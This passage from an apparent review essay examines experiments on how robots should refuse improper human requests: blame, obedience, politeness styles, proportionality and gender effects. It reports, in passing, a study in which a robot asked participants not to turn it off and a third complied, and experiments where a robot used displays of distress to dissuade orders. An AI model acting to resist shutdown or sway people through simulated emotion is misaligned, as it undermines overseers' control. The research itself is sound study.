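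In the same experiments, participants more strongly expected a robot than a human to sacrifice the one person, and they blamed a robot that didn't more than a human who didn't. If people hold robots to different standards, designers can't simply use the norms that people apply to each other.

Later work supports the finding about blame better than the finding about norms. Komatsu and colleagues reanalyzed 127 responses from the original study and found that 73.5% of participants called the sacrifice permissible for a robot and 65.4% for a human, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). Their own experiment included 422 Americans and 712 Japanese students. Among the Americans, 54.8% called the sacrifice permissible for the robot and 56.8% for the human. Only the Japanese participants were more permissive toward the robot (50.6%) than toward the human (39.7%).

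Across both countries, participants in that experiment gave a robot that did nothing an average blame score of 23.7, compared with 14.3 for a human who did nothing. When the agent made the sacrifice, the averages were almost equal, at 42.4 for the robot and 41.2 for the human. The American sample alone didn't show a statistically significant difference, but Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, had found extra blame for inactive robots in three further studies.

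These results exclude people who rejected the idea of judging a robot morally, about 25% of the Americans and 19% of the Japanese who read about one. Participants raised that objection more often when explaining their ratings of blame (18.2%) than when explaining what was permissible (4.6%), so people seem more willing to judge what a robot may do than to blame it.

Outside this dilemma, people do not consistently judge robots and humans differently. In Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), *Who's to Blame?*, people blamed agents that broke norms more than agents that followed them, and it made no difference whether the agent was a human or a machine. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports that people in the United States, Japan and Germany found an action about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or a robot, but their ratings of the pilot's moral responsibility differed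 strongly between the two. Wording also matters. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* reports that its initial pattern reversed after the researchers removed references to mental states from the stories and clarified the question about responsibility.

All of these studies concern what an agent did or should do. The ratings of Riley and of the person with the cup concern what a human asked for, but neither experiment had a human receive the request instead of the robot. Asking a human colleague to steal a paycode might seem worse, because the requester is trying to make an accomplice of someone who could lose their job. But asking a robot might seem worse if people suspect the requester chose a robot because it would be less able to refuse.

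## Whether people want the robot to refuse

People can think a robot shouldn't carry out a request without saying what it should do instead. When the student asks Pepper to look in the wallet, Pepper can say no, ask why the student wants to know, offer to fetch the owner, report the request to a member of staff, or stay silent and leave the wallet alone. It can also object and then look anyway. A person who rates looking as impermissible might be satisfied with any response that leaves the wallet closed.

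The experiments with Pepper and Riley can't show which response people prefer, because the researchers decided in advance that the robot would object. Wen and colleagues came closer to asking this question directly.

### Eighty-one out of a hundred

Wen and colleagues had 100 participants each read one short scenario and say whether the robot should comply with the request. Eighty-one said it should not and 19 said it should. Some wrote that a robot should obey a person's instructions whatever the request, but Wen and colleagues don't say how many.

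In a random sample of 100, this result would suggest that between 72% and 87% of people don't want the robot to comply. But the participants were Prolific users with an average age of 29, and 30 of them reported some formal training in robotics or AI, a far higher share than in the general public.

The result is also an average over eight requests that differ widely in severity. If the robot teacher gives out the answer to question 7, one student gains an unfair advantage. If the pharmacy robot dispenses Tim's medication a second time, Tim could be injured. In the mildest scenario, a robot is at a restaurant with a group of friends, one of whom asks it to order carrot cake for Robin, who hates it, and the worst likely outcome is that the cake goes uneaten.

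Wen and colleagues don't report how many people wanted the robot to comply in each scenario, but one of their graphs shows the minimum number who didn't. It counts the reasons that participants who wanted the robot not to comply wrote for it to give. In the carrot cake scenario, nine people cited the circumstances, such as Robin's dislike of the cake, so at least nine of the 12 or 13 people who read that scenario were against complying. By the same reasoning, at least eight were against dispensing the second dose and at least seven against giving out the exam answer. The true numbers could be higher, since many people who wanted a refusal wrote no reason for it.

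These minimums show that a majority opposed complying in each of the three scenarios, but not which majority was largest. Even exact counts wouldn't help much, because there were so few people. If 10 of 12 readers had opposed complying, the 95% interval for the true share would run from about 55% to 95%.

The many people who wanted the robot to refuse to order a cake may not have thought the request immoral. The scenario states that Robin hates carrot cake, so ordering it would waste money even if the friend had simply forgotten this. People can want a robot not to comply because a request is pointless, as with the clean clothes that a forgetful owner wants washed again.

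In another scenario, a friend asks the robot to keep Alex from finding out about a meeting he missed that was very important to him. Only three people given this scenario wrote a reason for refusing. Most of the others may have wanted the robot to keep the secret, or to refuse without giving a reason.

### People who wanted obedience and accepted a refusal

Participants also saw the robot refuse, in the words the language model GPT-4 had ranked most appropriate. They rated how appropriate the reply was on a five-point scale. The average was 4.21 among people who agreed with the robot about whether to comply and 3.37 among people who disagreed. The Bayes factor for this difference is about 135.

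GPT-4's first choice was a refusal in all eight scenarios, so the people who disagreed with the robot were the 19 who wanted it to comply. Their average rating was still above 3, the midpoint of the scale. Only nine of the 100 participants called the reply inappropriate, so at least ten of the 19 did not call it inappropriate, even though they had just said the robot should comply.

Some of them may have been rating the wording rather than the decision. Someone can think a shop should have accepted a return and still find the assistant's reply proper. The order of the questions may also have mattered. Before rating the reply, everyone had to choose the most important information for the robot to mention in its explanation, and this may have convinced the 19 that there was a good reason to refuse. Wen and colleagues suggest that robots might persuade people because people assume the robot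 understands the situation better than they do.

People's acceptance of a refusal also seems to depend very little on how wrong the request is. In the online experiment with Riley, Mott and colleagues had 200 people rate the appropriateness of the robot's reply from 1 to 7. The average was 5.71 when Riley asked for Sam's paycode and 5.34 when Riley suggested a prank. The same people rated the paycode request as far more wrong than the prank (6.52 compared with 3.57). The Bayes factor for an effect of the request on appropriateness is 0.814, which is inconclusive, but any effect must be small compared with the three-point gap in wrongness.

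This doesn't show that people wanted the robot to refuse the prank. They never saw a version in which it agreed to pretend not to recognize Sam, and the refusal might have seemed stuffy by comparison. Someone who would have enjoyed the prank could still rate a courteous refusal 5 out of 7, much as the participants who favored obedience did in the study by Wen and colleagues.

No experiment described so far had the same people judge both how wrong a request is and whether the robot should refuse it. Without both judgments, we can't say at what severity most people start wanting a refusal, or whether such a point exists.

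### Responses other than a plain no

When Wen and colleagues asked what the robot should say, most of the people who opposed complying wrote a direct refusal. Among the 76 people who gave the robot something to say, the graph shows 13 replies that softened or avoided a refusal. Five of these passed the request on to someone else, five offered an alternative, and the other three asked a question.

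Participants often paired the alternatives with a refusal. They wanted the robot to refuse the request but still help the person who made it. One participant had the robot teacher decline to give the answer but offer to help the student understand the question. Another had the robot doubt that Robin would enjoy carrot cake and ask what else it could order.

Indirect replies were most common in a scenario where the robot is a personal assistant to a man named Sean, and a colleague asks it to assign Sean more tasks. Five people avoided a plain no, for example by having the robot tell the colleague to wait until Sean was present. That makes sense, because there is nothing wrong with giving Sean more work if he or his manager decides to, but the robot lacks the authority to make that decision. Nobody wrote an indirect reply in the pharmacy scenario, where complying would be a mistake whoever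 approved it.

The figure of 13 out of 76 probably understates how many people would be content with something other than a refusal. Participants answered a yes-or-no question about complying, then chose the best information for explaining a refusal, and then wrote the robot's reply. If Wen and colleagues had listed "ask a person to decide" as an option, more people might have chosen it.

Participants in the online experiment with Riley noticed that referring a request to a person also has drawbacks. Mott and colleagues asked them what else they would want to know before judging such a robot in a real workplace. About 20 asked about the data it collects or who would see it. One asked whether it reports bad behavior to anyone else or tells the absent teammate when he returns. Others asked whether the robot had authority over the two people, or could punish them as well as scold them.

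A robot can refer a request to a person by telling the colleague who made it to ask Sean, or by telling Sean what the colleague asked. The second option also informs on the colleague. Some people might welcome that, and one participant thought that knowing the robot recorded requests would deter people from making bad ones. Another participant thought the robot had known the morally correct responses but hadn't always used the right emotional tone. This participant would not want to work with it.

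Another option is to have a person operate the robot and make the decision from the start. Mott (2024), in *Social Robot Interaction Design to Mitigate Risk in Sensitive and Adverse Contexts*, recommends this for robots in children's therapy, after interviewing therapists who used them and testing the controls with newcomers. A child may raise a painful subject without warning, and a poor answer from the robot could leave the child feeling judged. Therapists are trained for such moments. This works because a therapist is in the session anyway, but having to wait for an operator would be a nuisance for everyday requests such as game hints.

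### The case for obedience

The people who think robots should obey don't all mean the same thing. Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, asked 27 students at Tufts University how far a robot they had just worked with was supposed to obey them, from 1 ("No Obligation") to 9 ("Obey Without Question"). The average was 7.0 for a humanoid robot and 5.2 for a non-humanoid one. (The test statistic and the p-value printed for this difference don't match, so it's best not to make much of it.)

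They then asked the students what "supposed to" meant. About 13 said people had designed or programmed the robot to obey. Six said the robot could have done otherwise but ought to have obeyed in this task. One of these six wrote that robots should default to commands "in spite of their personal feelings". Three referred only to the task, and five thought that robots in general ought to obey humans or that designers ought to build them that way.

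People who gave the most common answer, that a robot was built to obey, were describing how it works, not really arguing that it should obey. They could consistently wish that its makers had built it differently. Only the last five students were defending a general rule.

There are reasonable arguments for such a rule. The requester often knows things that the robot doesn't, such as that the wallet is the student's own. An obedient robot is also predictable, and it is clear who is responsible for the result. A robot that refuses also enforces somebody's idea of right and wrong, most likely its manufacturer's. One participant in the online experiment with Riley wanted to know who had written the robot's code, to look for biases in its responses.

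But sometimes the robot knows more than the requester. A pharmacist who asks for a second dose would be glad to hear that Tim has already had his medication, but a rule of obedience would stop the robot from acting on that knowledge. The argument about responsibility also has a weakness, because blaming the pharmacist does not help Tim.

A defender of obedience could reply that the robot should mention the first dose and let the pharmacist decide. This is a much better rule because it uses what the robot knows and keeps a person in charge. It works when the requester has made an honest mistake, but it wouldn't stop the student who already knows whose wallet it is and wants to see inside anyway.

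Few people seem to want a robot to obey when the danger is obvious. In the written safety scenarios described earlier, participants had little trust in a robot that complied. Some of the 19 people in the study by Wen and colleagues might make an exception for such cases, since the study's scenarios were mostly about offices, classrooms and friends.

### What people expect when a robot objects

People who favor refusal also differ about its purpose. In *Confrontation and Cultivation*, Mott and Williams (2023) asked participants to imagine their first day as a "Robot Behavior Designer" for a team of humans and robots. Participants judged several scenes from that day in which a robot responded to a norm violation, in this case sexist language. The robot was not refusing an order in any of these scenes.

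Participants objected to responses that harmed the team's productivity, misplaced blame, hurt bystanders, or missed an opportunity to teach. Mott, whose dissertation includes a version of the study, reports considerable agreement among a varied group about what the responses are meant to achieve.

By these standards, Pepper must do more than leave the wallet closed. If it stays silent, the student learns nothing. If it says it can't see well enough to look inside, the student may think the request was fine and ask someone else. The concern for bystanders also applies to the wallet's owner, who isn't part of the conversation but has the most to lose from it.

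Participants disagreed more about whose job it was to respond. Some thought everyone on the team shared the responsibility, which would include a robot that counts as a teammate. Others thought it depended on a person's role. On the second view, a robot teaching a game or proctoring an exam has good standing to object, while people might expect a cleaning robot that overhears the same request not to get involved.

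These themes come from written answers, so they are better evidence of which considerations matter to people than of how many people hold each view. They also need some adapting to apply to requests, because a cleaning robot can ignore a sexist remark it overhears, but when someone tells it to open a desk drawer, it has to either open it or not.

### People who give the orders

All this evidence comes from observers, who, unlike requesters, lose nothing when the robot refuses. In *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, Briggs and Scheutz (2014) studied requesters by having students give orders to a robot that objected.

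Each student found a Nao robot in a room with a red, a blue and a yellow tower of aluminum cans. As the student watched, the robot put the last can on the red tower, raised its arms in triumph, and said that the tower had taken a long time to build and that it was very proud. The student's task was to tell the robot to knock towers down. One tower was enough to succeed, but students were told that the more cans fell, the better.

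The robot obeyed every order from some students, but with the others it protested when they told it to knock down the red tower. At the first order it said that it had just built the tower, and at the second that it had worked really hard on it. At the third it said "Please, no!", knelt, and made a sobbing noise. At the fourth it gave in and walked slowly to the tower with its head down. An experimenter in another room controlled the robot throughout.

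In later versions, a second robot had watched the first one build the tower. The student gave the orders to this observer, which protested on the builder's behalf. Briggs, Gessell and colleagues used the same setup to compare a humanoid observer with a non-humanoid one.

| Source | What the robot did | Students | Had the red tower knocked down | Left it standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briggs and Scheutz | Obeyed without protest | 10 | 10 | 0 |
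| Briggs and Scheutz | Protested for its own tower | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Briggs and Scheutz | Protested for its own tower | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Briggs and Scheutz | Protested for another robot's tower | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Briggs, Gessell and colleagues | Humanoid, protested for another robot's tower | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Briggs, Gessell and colleagues | Non-humanoid, protested for another robot's tower | 14 | 11 | 3 |

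(For the group of 13 in the third row, Briggs and Scheutz give five in their results and six in their discussion.)

Of the 64 students who met a protesting robot, 38 insisted until it knocked the red tower down and 26 left the tower standing. Everyone whose robot didn't protest had it knock the tower down, but that group had only ten people.

Briggs and Scheutz call the difference in their first experiment significant, with p = 0.043. This is the one-sided probability that, if four of the 20 students were going to spare the tower regardless, all four would be in the protest group. The probability that all four would be in the same group, whether protest or not, is twice that, or 0.087, so the first experiment is weak evidence by itself. Still, the protest probably did change what some people did. Adding the other protest groups lowers the one-sided probability to about 0.009, although the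 students in those groups took part in separate experiments.

The robot's protest also made students less comfortable giving the order. In the first experiment, they rated their comfort at 5.0 out of 9 when the robot protested and 8.5 when it didn't. They rated the protesting robot less cooperative, at 6.1 compared with 8.7, but 6.1 is still above the midpoint. They may have rated it that high because it knocked down the other towers without complaint and would give in about the red one if pressed.

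Some students tried to bargain, although the instructions listed only four commands the robot would understand. One offered to help rebuild the tower. Another rebuilt the yellow tower in front of the red one, apparently hoping the robot would knock both down at once. This workaround suggests that the robot's objection hadn't changed the student's mind.

In the groups where the robot protested, students who had the tower knocked down found the robot more annoying than those who left it standing, though both averages were low (3.4 compared with 1.6 out of 9). Annoyance may have made students more likely to insist, or insisting may have made them more annoyed, since those who insisted heard every stage of the protest, including the sobbing, while those who gave up early heard less of it.

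### Why they gave way

Students who spared the tower did not necessarily think that knocking it down was wrong. In the experiment by Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, six of the seven students who spared it explained why. Five mentioned the robot's distress or their own unease, including one who wrote of feeling too guilty. The sixth saw no point in asking again, wrongly doubting that the robot would ever knock the tower down.

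Some people also do what a robot asks when it has no moral argument. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, told 106 participants to turn a robot off after working with it. The robot then asked them not to, and 33% left it on. Participants with more positive attitudes toward robots were more likely to do so.

Participants who felt discomfort and tension at the robot's request were also more likely to go along with it. Briggs and Scheutz found no significant difference in discomfort between the students who spared the tower and those who didn't, but their groups were so small that they could easily have missed one. If people comply because they feel uneasy, a robot could dissuade someone from a good order just as well as from a bad one.

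Briggs and Scheutz defend protest because a robot that only refuses gets in the requester's way without changing the requester's mind. This matters in the wallet case because the student can open the wallet without Pepper's help. But they also warn that displays of distress can upset people, and that people may become attached to a machine that only simulates feelings.

Protesting and then obeying is a poor response to a serious request. The Nao obeyed anyone who repeated an order four times. If the pharmacy robot did the same, a busy pharmacist could get the second dose by insisting. It would be better for a robot to be persuaded by reasons rather than repetition. For example, Pepper might decline to look in the wallet, then agree once the student explains that the absent player has phoned and asked somebody to check it for her bus pass.

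### Comparing observers with requesters

The share of observers who opposed complying (81%) and the share of students who insisted on getting their way (59%) measure different things. The observers said what a robot should do about a request that the researchers had chosen as a norm violation, while the students were carrying out a task in which the goal was to knock down cans. Many of the students could have believed both that robots should refuse improper requests and that this request was proper.

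The students' views of the task support this. Briggs, Gessell and colleagues asked the students to rate, from 1 (no) to 9 (yes), whether the robot was supposed to knock down the red tower. Students who spared the tower averaged 3.9 and students who didn't averaged 7.7. But they answered after the task, so some may have adjusted their opinion to fit what they had done.

The students also had little to gain by knocking down the red tower and little to lose by upsetting the robot. Briggs and Scheutz doubt that many would have left it standing if there had been a sizable cash reward for knocking down all the towers. They add that people might take more care not to upset a robot they expected to work with again. Someone who wants exam answers or a colleague's paycode has much more to gain than the students did from knocking down one more tower.

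The in-person experiment with Riley put participants in the requester's place but scripted their requests. None of them wanted Sam's paycode, so they weren't disappointed when the robot refused to provide it. A better test would give some participants a real reason to ask, such as a bonus for a faster time, and let them decide whether to ask the robot to change the clock. Other participants would watch the recordings, and both groups would say whether the robot should have agreed. If requesters favored agreeing more than observers did, some of the difference could come from who chose to ask. Comparing observers with everyone who had the chance to ask, whether or not they did, would avoid that problem.

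## How firm the refusal should be

A robot asked to look in a wallet can refuse with a gentle hint of disapproval or with a scolding. Jackson and colleagues hypothesized that people would prefer *proportionality*, meaning that the more severe the request, the more the refusal should threaten the requester's face.

In their videos, Pepper replies either with a question that begins "Are you sure that you should be asking me" or with a rebuke that ends "It's wrong!" For both requests, participants found the rebuke harsher than the question. They also rated whether each reply was harsh enough, on the scale where 50 is ideal.

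| Request | Pepper's reply | Judgment of its harshness | Bayes factor for that judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | Question | About right | 1.43 |
| Hint | Rebuke | Too harsh | 88,850 |
| Wallet | Question | Not harsh enough | 2.65 |
| Wallet | Rebuke | About right | 2.96 |

All four results are in the direction that proportionality predicts, but three have Bayes factors below 3, which is weak evidence. The experiment supports the claim that a robot shouldn't scold someone who asks for a hint in a board game much better than the claim that it should be stern when a request involves a wallet.

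Jackson and colleagues also measured how much participants liked Pepper before any improper request and again after each exchange. The average fell after all four exchanges, including the one in which Pepper responded to the wallet request with only a question, but the drop was clear only when Pepper rebuked the student for asking for a hint (a Bayes factor of 96).

They conclude that designers should err on the side of the milder refusal when a robot isn't sure how serious a request is. A robot will sometimes misjudge this, and people will like it less if it scolds them over something trivial. If it is too gentle about something serious, they will like it about as much as before.

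### Why being liked may be the wrong goal

This argument is only about how likeable the robot seems. A refusal should also make clear to the student that looking in the wallet is wrong, and perhaps discourage the student from opening it when Pepper isn't watching. A viewer can find Pepper pleasant and still think it was too lenient with the student. The likeability questionnaire measures qualities such as friendliness and kindness, so it favors gentle replies.

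Other ratings from the same experiment suggest that participants did mind the gentle reply. After Pepper answered the wallet request with a question, participants rated its politeness at 66.6 on average, where 50 is ideal (the Bayes factor for "too polite" is about 23 million). They had already rated it at 59.8 after the introductory video, so some of the excess came from Pepper's general manner. But the question made Pepper seem even more polite (a Bayes factor of 7.2).

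*Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance* (Jackson, Williams and Smith, 2020), the larger follow-up with the Nao, gives stronger evidence that a robot can be too soft. Its 118 participants again found the rebuke too harsh for the hint, and this time they also clearly found the question not harsh enough for the wallet (p < 0.001 for both).

The size of each error, in standard deviations, is the test statistic divided by the square root of the number of participants:

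- rebuke for the hint: 5.084 / √118 ≈ 0.47 too harsh
- question about the wallet: 6.385 / √118 ≈ 0.59 too soft

So the gentle reply to the serious request was, if anything, further from the ideal than the rebuke for the hint. The wording may have contributed, since Pepper's question named the wallet, while the Nao only asked whether the student should be "asking me to do that", which is easier to dismiss.

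Designers have to decide what a refusal is for before they can use the original advice to err on the mild side. These results don't support the advice as a way to get the harshness right, but it still has some support as a way to keep the robot liked, because the men in the larger experiment also liked the robot less after it rebuked someone over the hint.

### Four ways of saying no

A question and a rebuke are only two of the ways to refuse. Mott and colleagues took four from the theory of politeness and wrote one reply in each style for the Furhat robot to give to Riley:

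- Blunt ("bald on record" in the theory): "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable."
- Familiar ("positive politeness"): the robot calls Riley a friend, suggests that Riley is getting impatient for Sam to return, and asks, "Well, aren't you trying to get us written up today?"
- Formal ("negative politeness"): the robot apologizes and says it has a duty to remind Riley that "on this team, we don't ask such things."
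- Vague ("off-record"): "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say."

According to the theory, these run from the harshest to the mildest. The 31 people who took part in person also found the blunt reply the harshest, rating it 4.95 on a scale from 1 (extremely polite) to 7 (extremely harsh). But they found the formal reply the mildest, at 2.19, followed by the vague one at 2.93 and the familiar one at 3.27. Mott and colleagues suspect that the vague reply sounded passive-aggressive because the robot couldn't manage the light, offhand tone it needed.

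Participants also rated how appropriate each reply was and how likely it was to deal effectively with what was wrong with the request. The effectiveness ratings are participants' opinions, since Riley never reacts. The table gives the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, for the in-person experiment and the online repeat by Mott and colleagues.

| Reply | Effective, in person | Effective, online | Appropriate, in person | Appropriate, online |
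|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 5.32 | 5.17 | 5.11 | 5.76 |
| Familiar | 4.12 | 4.63 | 4.62 | 5.24 |
| Formal | 5.00 | 5.13 | 5.85 | 6.14 |
| Vague | 3.65 | 4.05 | 4.62 | 5.14 |

The two direct replies, blunt and formal, did better than the two indirect ones in both groups. The online evidence for this is strong. Comparing each direct reply with each indirect one on both questions gives eight Bayes factors, the smallest of which is 14.

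One online participant complained that the robot's reply didn't even amount to a yes or a no. Mott and colleagues add that people may not think a robot has the standing to be chummy with them, and that familiar language encourages false ideas about a robot's feelings and friendships. This is a fair objection to calling Riley a friend. But the formal reply, which people liked best, also suggests feelings and membership when it says "I am sorry" and speaks of what "we" do on this team.

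The experiments also tested only one reply in each style, so they are better evidence against two particular replies than against indirect language in general. The familiar reply would sound strange from anyone, and a better-written one might have done well. Pepper's question was indirect too, and people found it about right for the hint.

The in-person group and the online group differed most over how harsh the blunt reply was. People who made the request themselves and were answered by the robot rated it at 4.95, while people who watched on video rated it at 3.83, slightly on the polite side of the midpoint. The formal reply scored almost the same in both groups (2.19 and 2.25). A rebuke may feel harsher to the person receiving it than to someone watching, in which case videos underestimate its harshness. However, the groups also differed in age and background, which might explain the gap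 instead.

### Whether firmness should vary with the request

None of this settles whether the reply should depend on the request. The best evidence is participants' ratings of how well the reply matched the request, on a scale where 4 is ideal and a lower number means the reply was too polite.

Both the request and the style of reply affected these ratings. But there was evidence against an *interaction*, in which the difference between two styles changes from one request to another. In person, the Bayes factor for an interaction was 0.09, so the data are about 11 times as likely without one as with one. Mott and colleagues conclude that their results don't support ordinary proportionality, in which harsher replies go with worse requests.

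Jackson and colleagues had found the same pattern in their ratings of harshness. The request and the reply each affected the ratings, and the two didn't interact. The researchers counted this as support for proportionality.

Jackson and colleagues have the better argument, because proportionality doesn't require an interaction when the ideal rating is in the middle of the scale. Suppose a blunt reply always scores one point higher than a formal one, and any reply to a prank scores one point higher than the same reply to a theft. If the blunt reply to the theft scores a perfect 4, the formal reply to the theft scores 3, the blunt reply to the prank scores 5, and the formal reply to the prank also scores a perfect 4.

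| Reply | Theft | Prank |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 4 | 5 |
| Formal | 3 | 4 |

The blunt reply is right for the theft and the formal one for the prank. This is consistent with proportionality, even though the replies differ by one point in both columns.

The same reasoning applies to the real ratings. The online experiment found even stronger evidence against an interaction (0.046), so we can estimate the rating for any pairing of reply and request by adding their averages and subtracting the overall average, 3.35. For a blunt reply to the paycode request, the estimate is 3.75 + 2.83 − 3.35 = 3.23.

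| Request | Blunt | Familiar | Formal | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with Sam's paycode | 3.23 | 2.87 | 2.38 | 2.83 |
| Cheating | 4.01 | 3.65 | 3.16 | 3.61 |
| Disparaging Sam | 3.48 | 3.12 | 2.63 | 3.08 |
| Prank on Sam | 4.28 | 3.92 | 3.43 | 3.88 |

The blunt reply comes closest to 4 for the three worse requests, and the familiar and vague replies come closest for the prank. This fits the ordinary view that worse requests call for firmer refusals, although the differences in the bottom row are small. The figures are also estimated averages, and an average can be near 4 even if some people found the reply too soft and others found it too harsh.

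Mott and colleagues give a further reason not to dismiss proportionality. All of Riley's misdeeds are requests, so they cover only part of the range of possible violations. People would probably care much more about a mismatch between response and violation if the robot denounced someone for sneezing loudly or gently chided someone for a slap.

### Bounded proportionality

Mott and colleagues propose a modified principle, *bounded proportionality*, in which the robot still varies its harshness but uses only direct, formal language. In their scenario, it would give the blunt reply to requests with material consequences (the paycode and cheating) and the formal reply to requests that could only hurt feelings (disparaging Sam and the prank).

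The obvious alternative to varying the reply is to give the formal one every time. In the in-person experiment, participants rated the formal reply the most appropriate for cheating, disparagement and the prank. For the paycode, the formal reply (5.87) and the blunt reply (5.77) effectively tied. Mott and colleagues rightly argue that a robot that was always blunt would be less appropriate than one that varied its replies, but they don't compare the varying robot with one that was always formal.

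Their averages for each pairing make the comparison possible.

| Rule for the robot | Effectiveness | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Always blunt | 5.32 | 5.11 |
| Always formal | 5.00 | 5.85 |
| Blunt for the paycode and cheating, formal otherwise | 5.32 | 5.68 |

The strongest argument for bounded proportionality is that the mixed rule is as effective as always being blunt and almost as appropriate as always being formal. It works because the blunt reply seemed more effective against the two requests with material consequences (5.78 vs. 5.32 for the paycode and 5.84 vs. 5.03 for cheating), while the two replies were about equally effective against the others.

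The mixed rule scores 0.32 higher on effectiveness than always replying formally, but 0.17 lower on appropriateness. Which rule is better depends on how much you value each, and with 31 participants neither difference is certain. The formal reply was never clearly less appropriate, so someone who cares mainly about appropriateness has no reason to vary it.

The online experiment weakens the case further. Participants found the blunt and formal replies equally effective, with a Bayes factor of 0.11 for a difference, or about 9 to 1 against one. There was also evidence that the effectiveness of a reply didn't depend on the request (a Bayes factor of 0.123 for an interaction). The advantage of being blunt about cheating, which had made the mixed rule attractive, didn't appear in this larger sample.

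The formal reply was still more appropriate than the blunt one (Bayes factor 4.4). It is unclear whether this preference varies with the request, because the Bayes factor for that interaction is 1.28. On these two questions, always being formal looks at least as good as the mixed rule, and it is simpler.

Mott and colleagues nevertheless say that their online results support bounded proportionality more clearly than the earlier results did. Under that proposal, a robot should refuse directly and vary how harsh it is. The online results strongly support being direct, but they don't show that people prefer a robot that switches between the two direct replies. If people prefer the same kind of reply whatever the request, that is a reason not to vary it.

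A defender of bounded proportionality can point to the ratings of how well the reply matched the request. Online, the formal reply averaged 2.90, further from the ideal of 4 than any other style, because people thought it more polite than the requests deserved. But this doesn't favor the mixed rule either. By the estimates above, the blunt reply is a closer match than the formal one for all four requests, including the prank. (The same calculation for the in-person experiment puts the formal reply slightly closer for the prank, at 3.45 compared with 4.70.)

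The ratings conflict with the mixed rule, which gives the blunt reply to the cheat and the formal one to the person who insults a colleague. Online participants apparently wanted a firmer response to the insult. They thought cheating and disparaging Sam equally wrong, but they found the robot's replies more excessively polite when Riley disparaged Sam (an average of 3.08) than when Riley tried to cheat (3.61), with a Bayes factor of about 211 for the difference.

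People thought the formal reply was too polite but also the most appropriate. These judgments are compatible if participants took the question about matching to be about what Riley deserves, and the question about appropriateness to be about how the robot should behave. We often approve of people who are more courteous than the situation requires, such as a shop assistant who stays civil with a rude customer.

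Participants in both experiments heard all four styles of reply, so none of them saw a robot follow any of these rules. A robot that gave the same formal answer to a joke and to a theft might seem mechanical after a few days, or suggest that the two are equally bad. Researchers could test this by having one group work with a robot that is always formal and another with a robot that varies its replies.

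### Other reasons to be firmer or softer

People think firmness should depend on more than severity. One online participant said a harsher reply would be justified if Riley had a history of inappropriate requests, but a politer one would make more sense the first time. The robot would then have to remember who had asked for what, which would add to the participants' worries about the data it collects.

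Sixteen participants also raised the robot's authority over the workers. Mott and colleagues suggest that a harsh reply might imply that the robot has power over the person it criticizes. "Your request is unacceptable" sounds different coming from a machine that keeps the time than from one that reports to your manager. If they are right, a robot with the power to punish may need to refuse more mildly than a powerless one to have the same effect.

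Most of the participants were North American, and people elsewhere might not share the preference for direct language.

### Male and female robots

The same words may also seem harsher from one robot than from another. Pepper has a narrow waist, a skirt-like lower half and a feminine voice, and Jackson and colleagues worried that these features had affected the reactions in their first experiment. They chose the Nao for the larger experiment because its body is less clearly gendered.

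Half the participants saw a Nao robot called Bob, with a male voice and blue subtitles, and half saw one called Alice, with a female voice and pink subtitles. Either a man or a woman made the requests. The robot's gender, the requester's gender and the participant's own gender (54 women and 64 men) defined eight groups of about 15 people. Each person saw both requests with both replies.

Gender affected the ratings in several ways:

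- Men tended to like the male robot more after a rebuke and the female robot less (p = 0.002).
- Women tended to prefer a robot that refused someone of its own gender, though less so when it gave a rebuke and the request was serious.
- Participants tended to find robots of their own gender less harsh (p = 0.007).
- Participants found the robot more excessively polite when it refused a man than when it refused a woman (p = 0.002).

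Jackson and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that people find it more acceptable for a male robot than a female one to threaten face, and more acceptable for a robot to threaten a man's face than a woman's. This would fit a stereotype that women are nicer and a tendency to see men as responsible for their actions and women as needing protection. The other is that people favor robots whose gender matches their own or the requester's. If the first explanation is right, people should react badly to a female robot that refuses a woman, but if the second is right, they should react well.

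The researchers had predicted that people would think less of a robot for refusing a man, and found roughly the opposite, so they came up with the explanation about men's responsibility after seeing the results. The number of tests is also a concern. With five factors, there are 31 possible effects on each rating, or 124 across the four ratings. Even if gender, the request and the reply made no difference, about six of these would reach significance at the 5% level by chance. For several of the gender effects, no comparison between two groups was significant.

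It is reasonable to believe gender matters here, but not to rely on any one of these patterns. There is much stronger evidence that the request and the reply affect harshness. Both effects were large and appeared in both experiments, and the effect of the request held whichever person asked.

### Replies to sexist abuse

In *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour*, Winkle, Melsión and colleagues (2021) tried making a female robot firmer rather than gentler, even though people may dislike being scolded by one. They showed 311 Swedish pupils aged 10 to 15 videos of a Furhat robot with a female face and voice. The robot, called Sara, invites two students to study robotics and says that it would especially like to work with girls. The male student insults it, and in the version for older pupils he also says that girls belong in the kitchen.

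Sara doesn't have to refuse a request here, but its choice of how firmly to respond is similar. In the older pupils' version, it gives one of three replies:

- It declines to engage: "I won't respond to that." (Apple's assistant Siri used this reply to insults in 2020.)
- It argues: "That's not true, gender balanced teams make better robots."
- It attacks: "No! You are an idiot. I wouldn't want to work with you anyway!"

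Girls found the robot more credible when it argued or attacked than when it declined to engage. The type of reply did not affect how credible boys found it, but arguing may have reduced their gender bias.

Winkle, Jackson and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse* with 225 adults at universities in the United States, Japan and Sweden. Jackson reports in his thesis that the robot was again more credible when it argued than when it declined to engage, among both men and women (Bayes factor 7.9). The evidence about the attacking response was inconclusive. So the gain in credibility seems to come from giving a reason, and attacking back may add nothing.

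The effect on bias did not reappear. After watching the video, participants agreed a little more strongly that it is important to encourage girls to study computer science, but the change was the same whichever reply they had heard. The increase may have come from what Sara said about girls in robotics before the insult.

When Jackson asked the 66 American participants to choose the best type of reply, about 63% of the men and 82% of the women chose an empathetic reply without an apology, in which the robot says that it understands the student's frustration and is trying to help. This fits poorly with proportionality, since the student has just been abusive and the reply barely criticizes him. But the only options were two kinds of empathetic reply, avoidance, and a counterattack, so participants couldn't choose a reasoned argument, the reply that had made the robot more credible.

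### Whether robots should meet expectations of politeness

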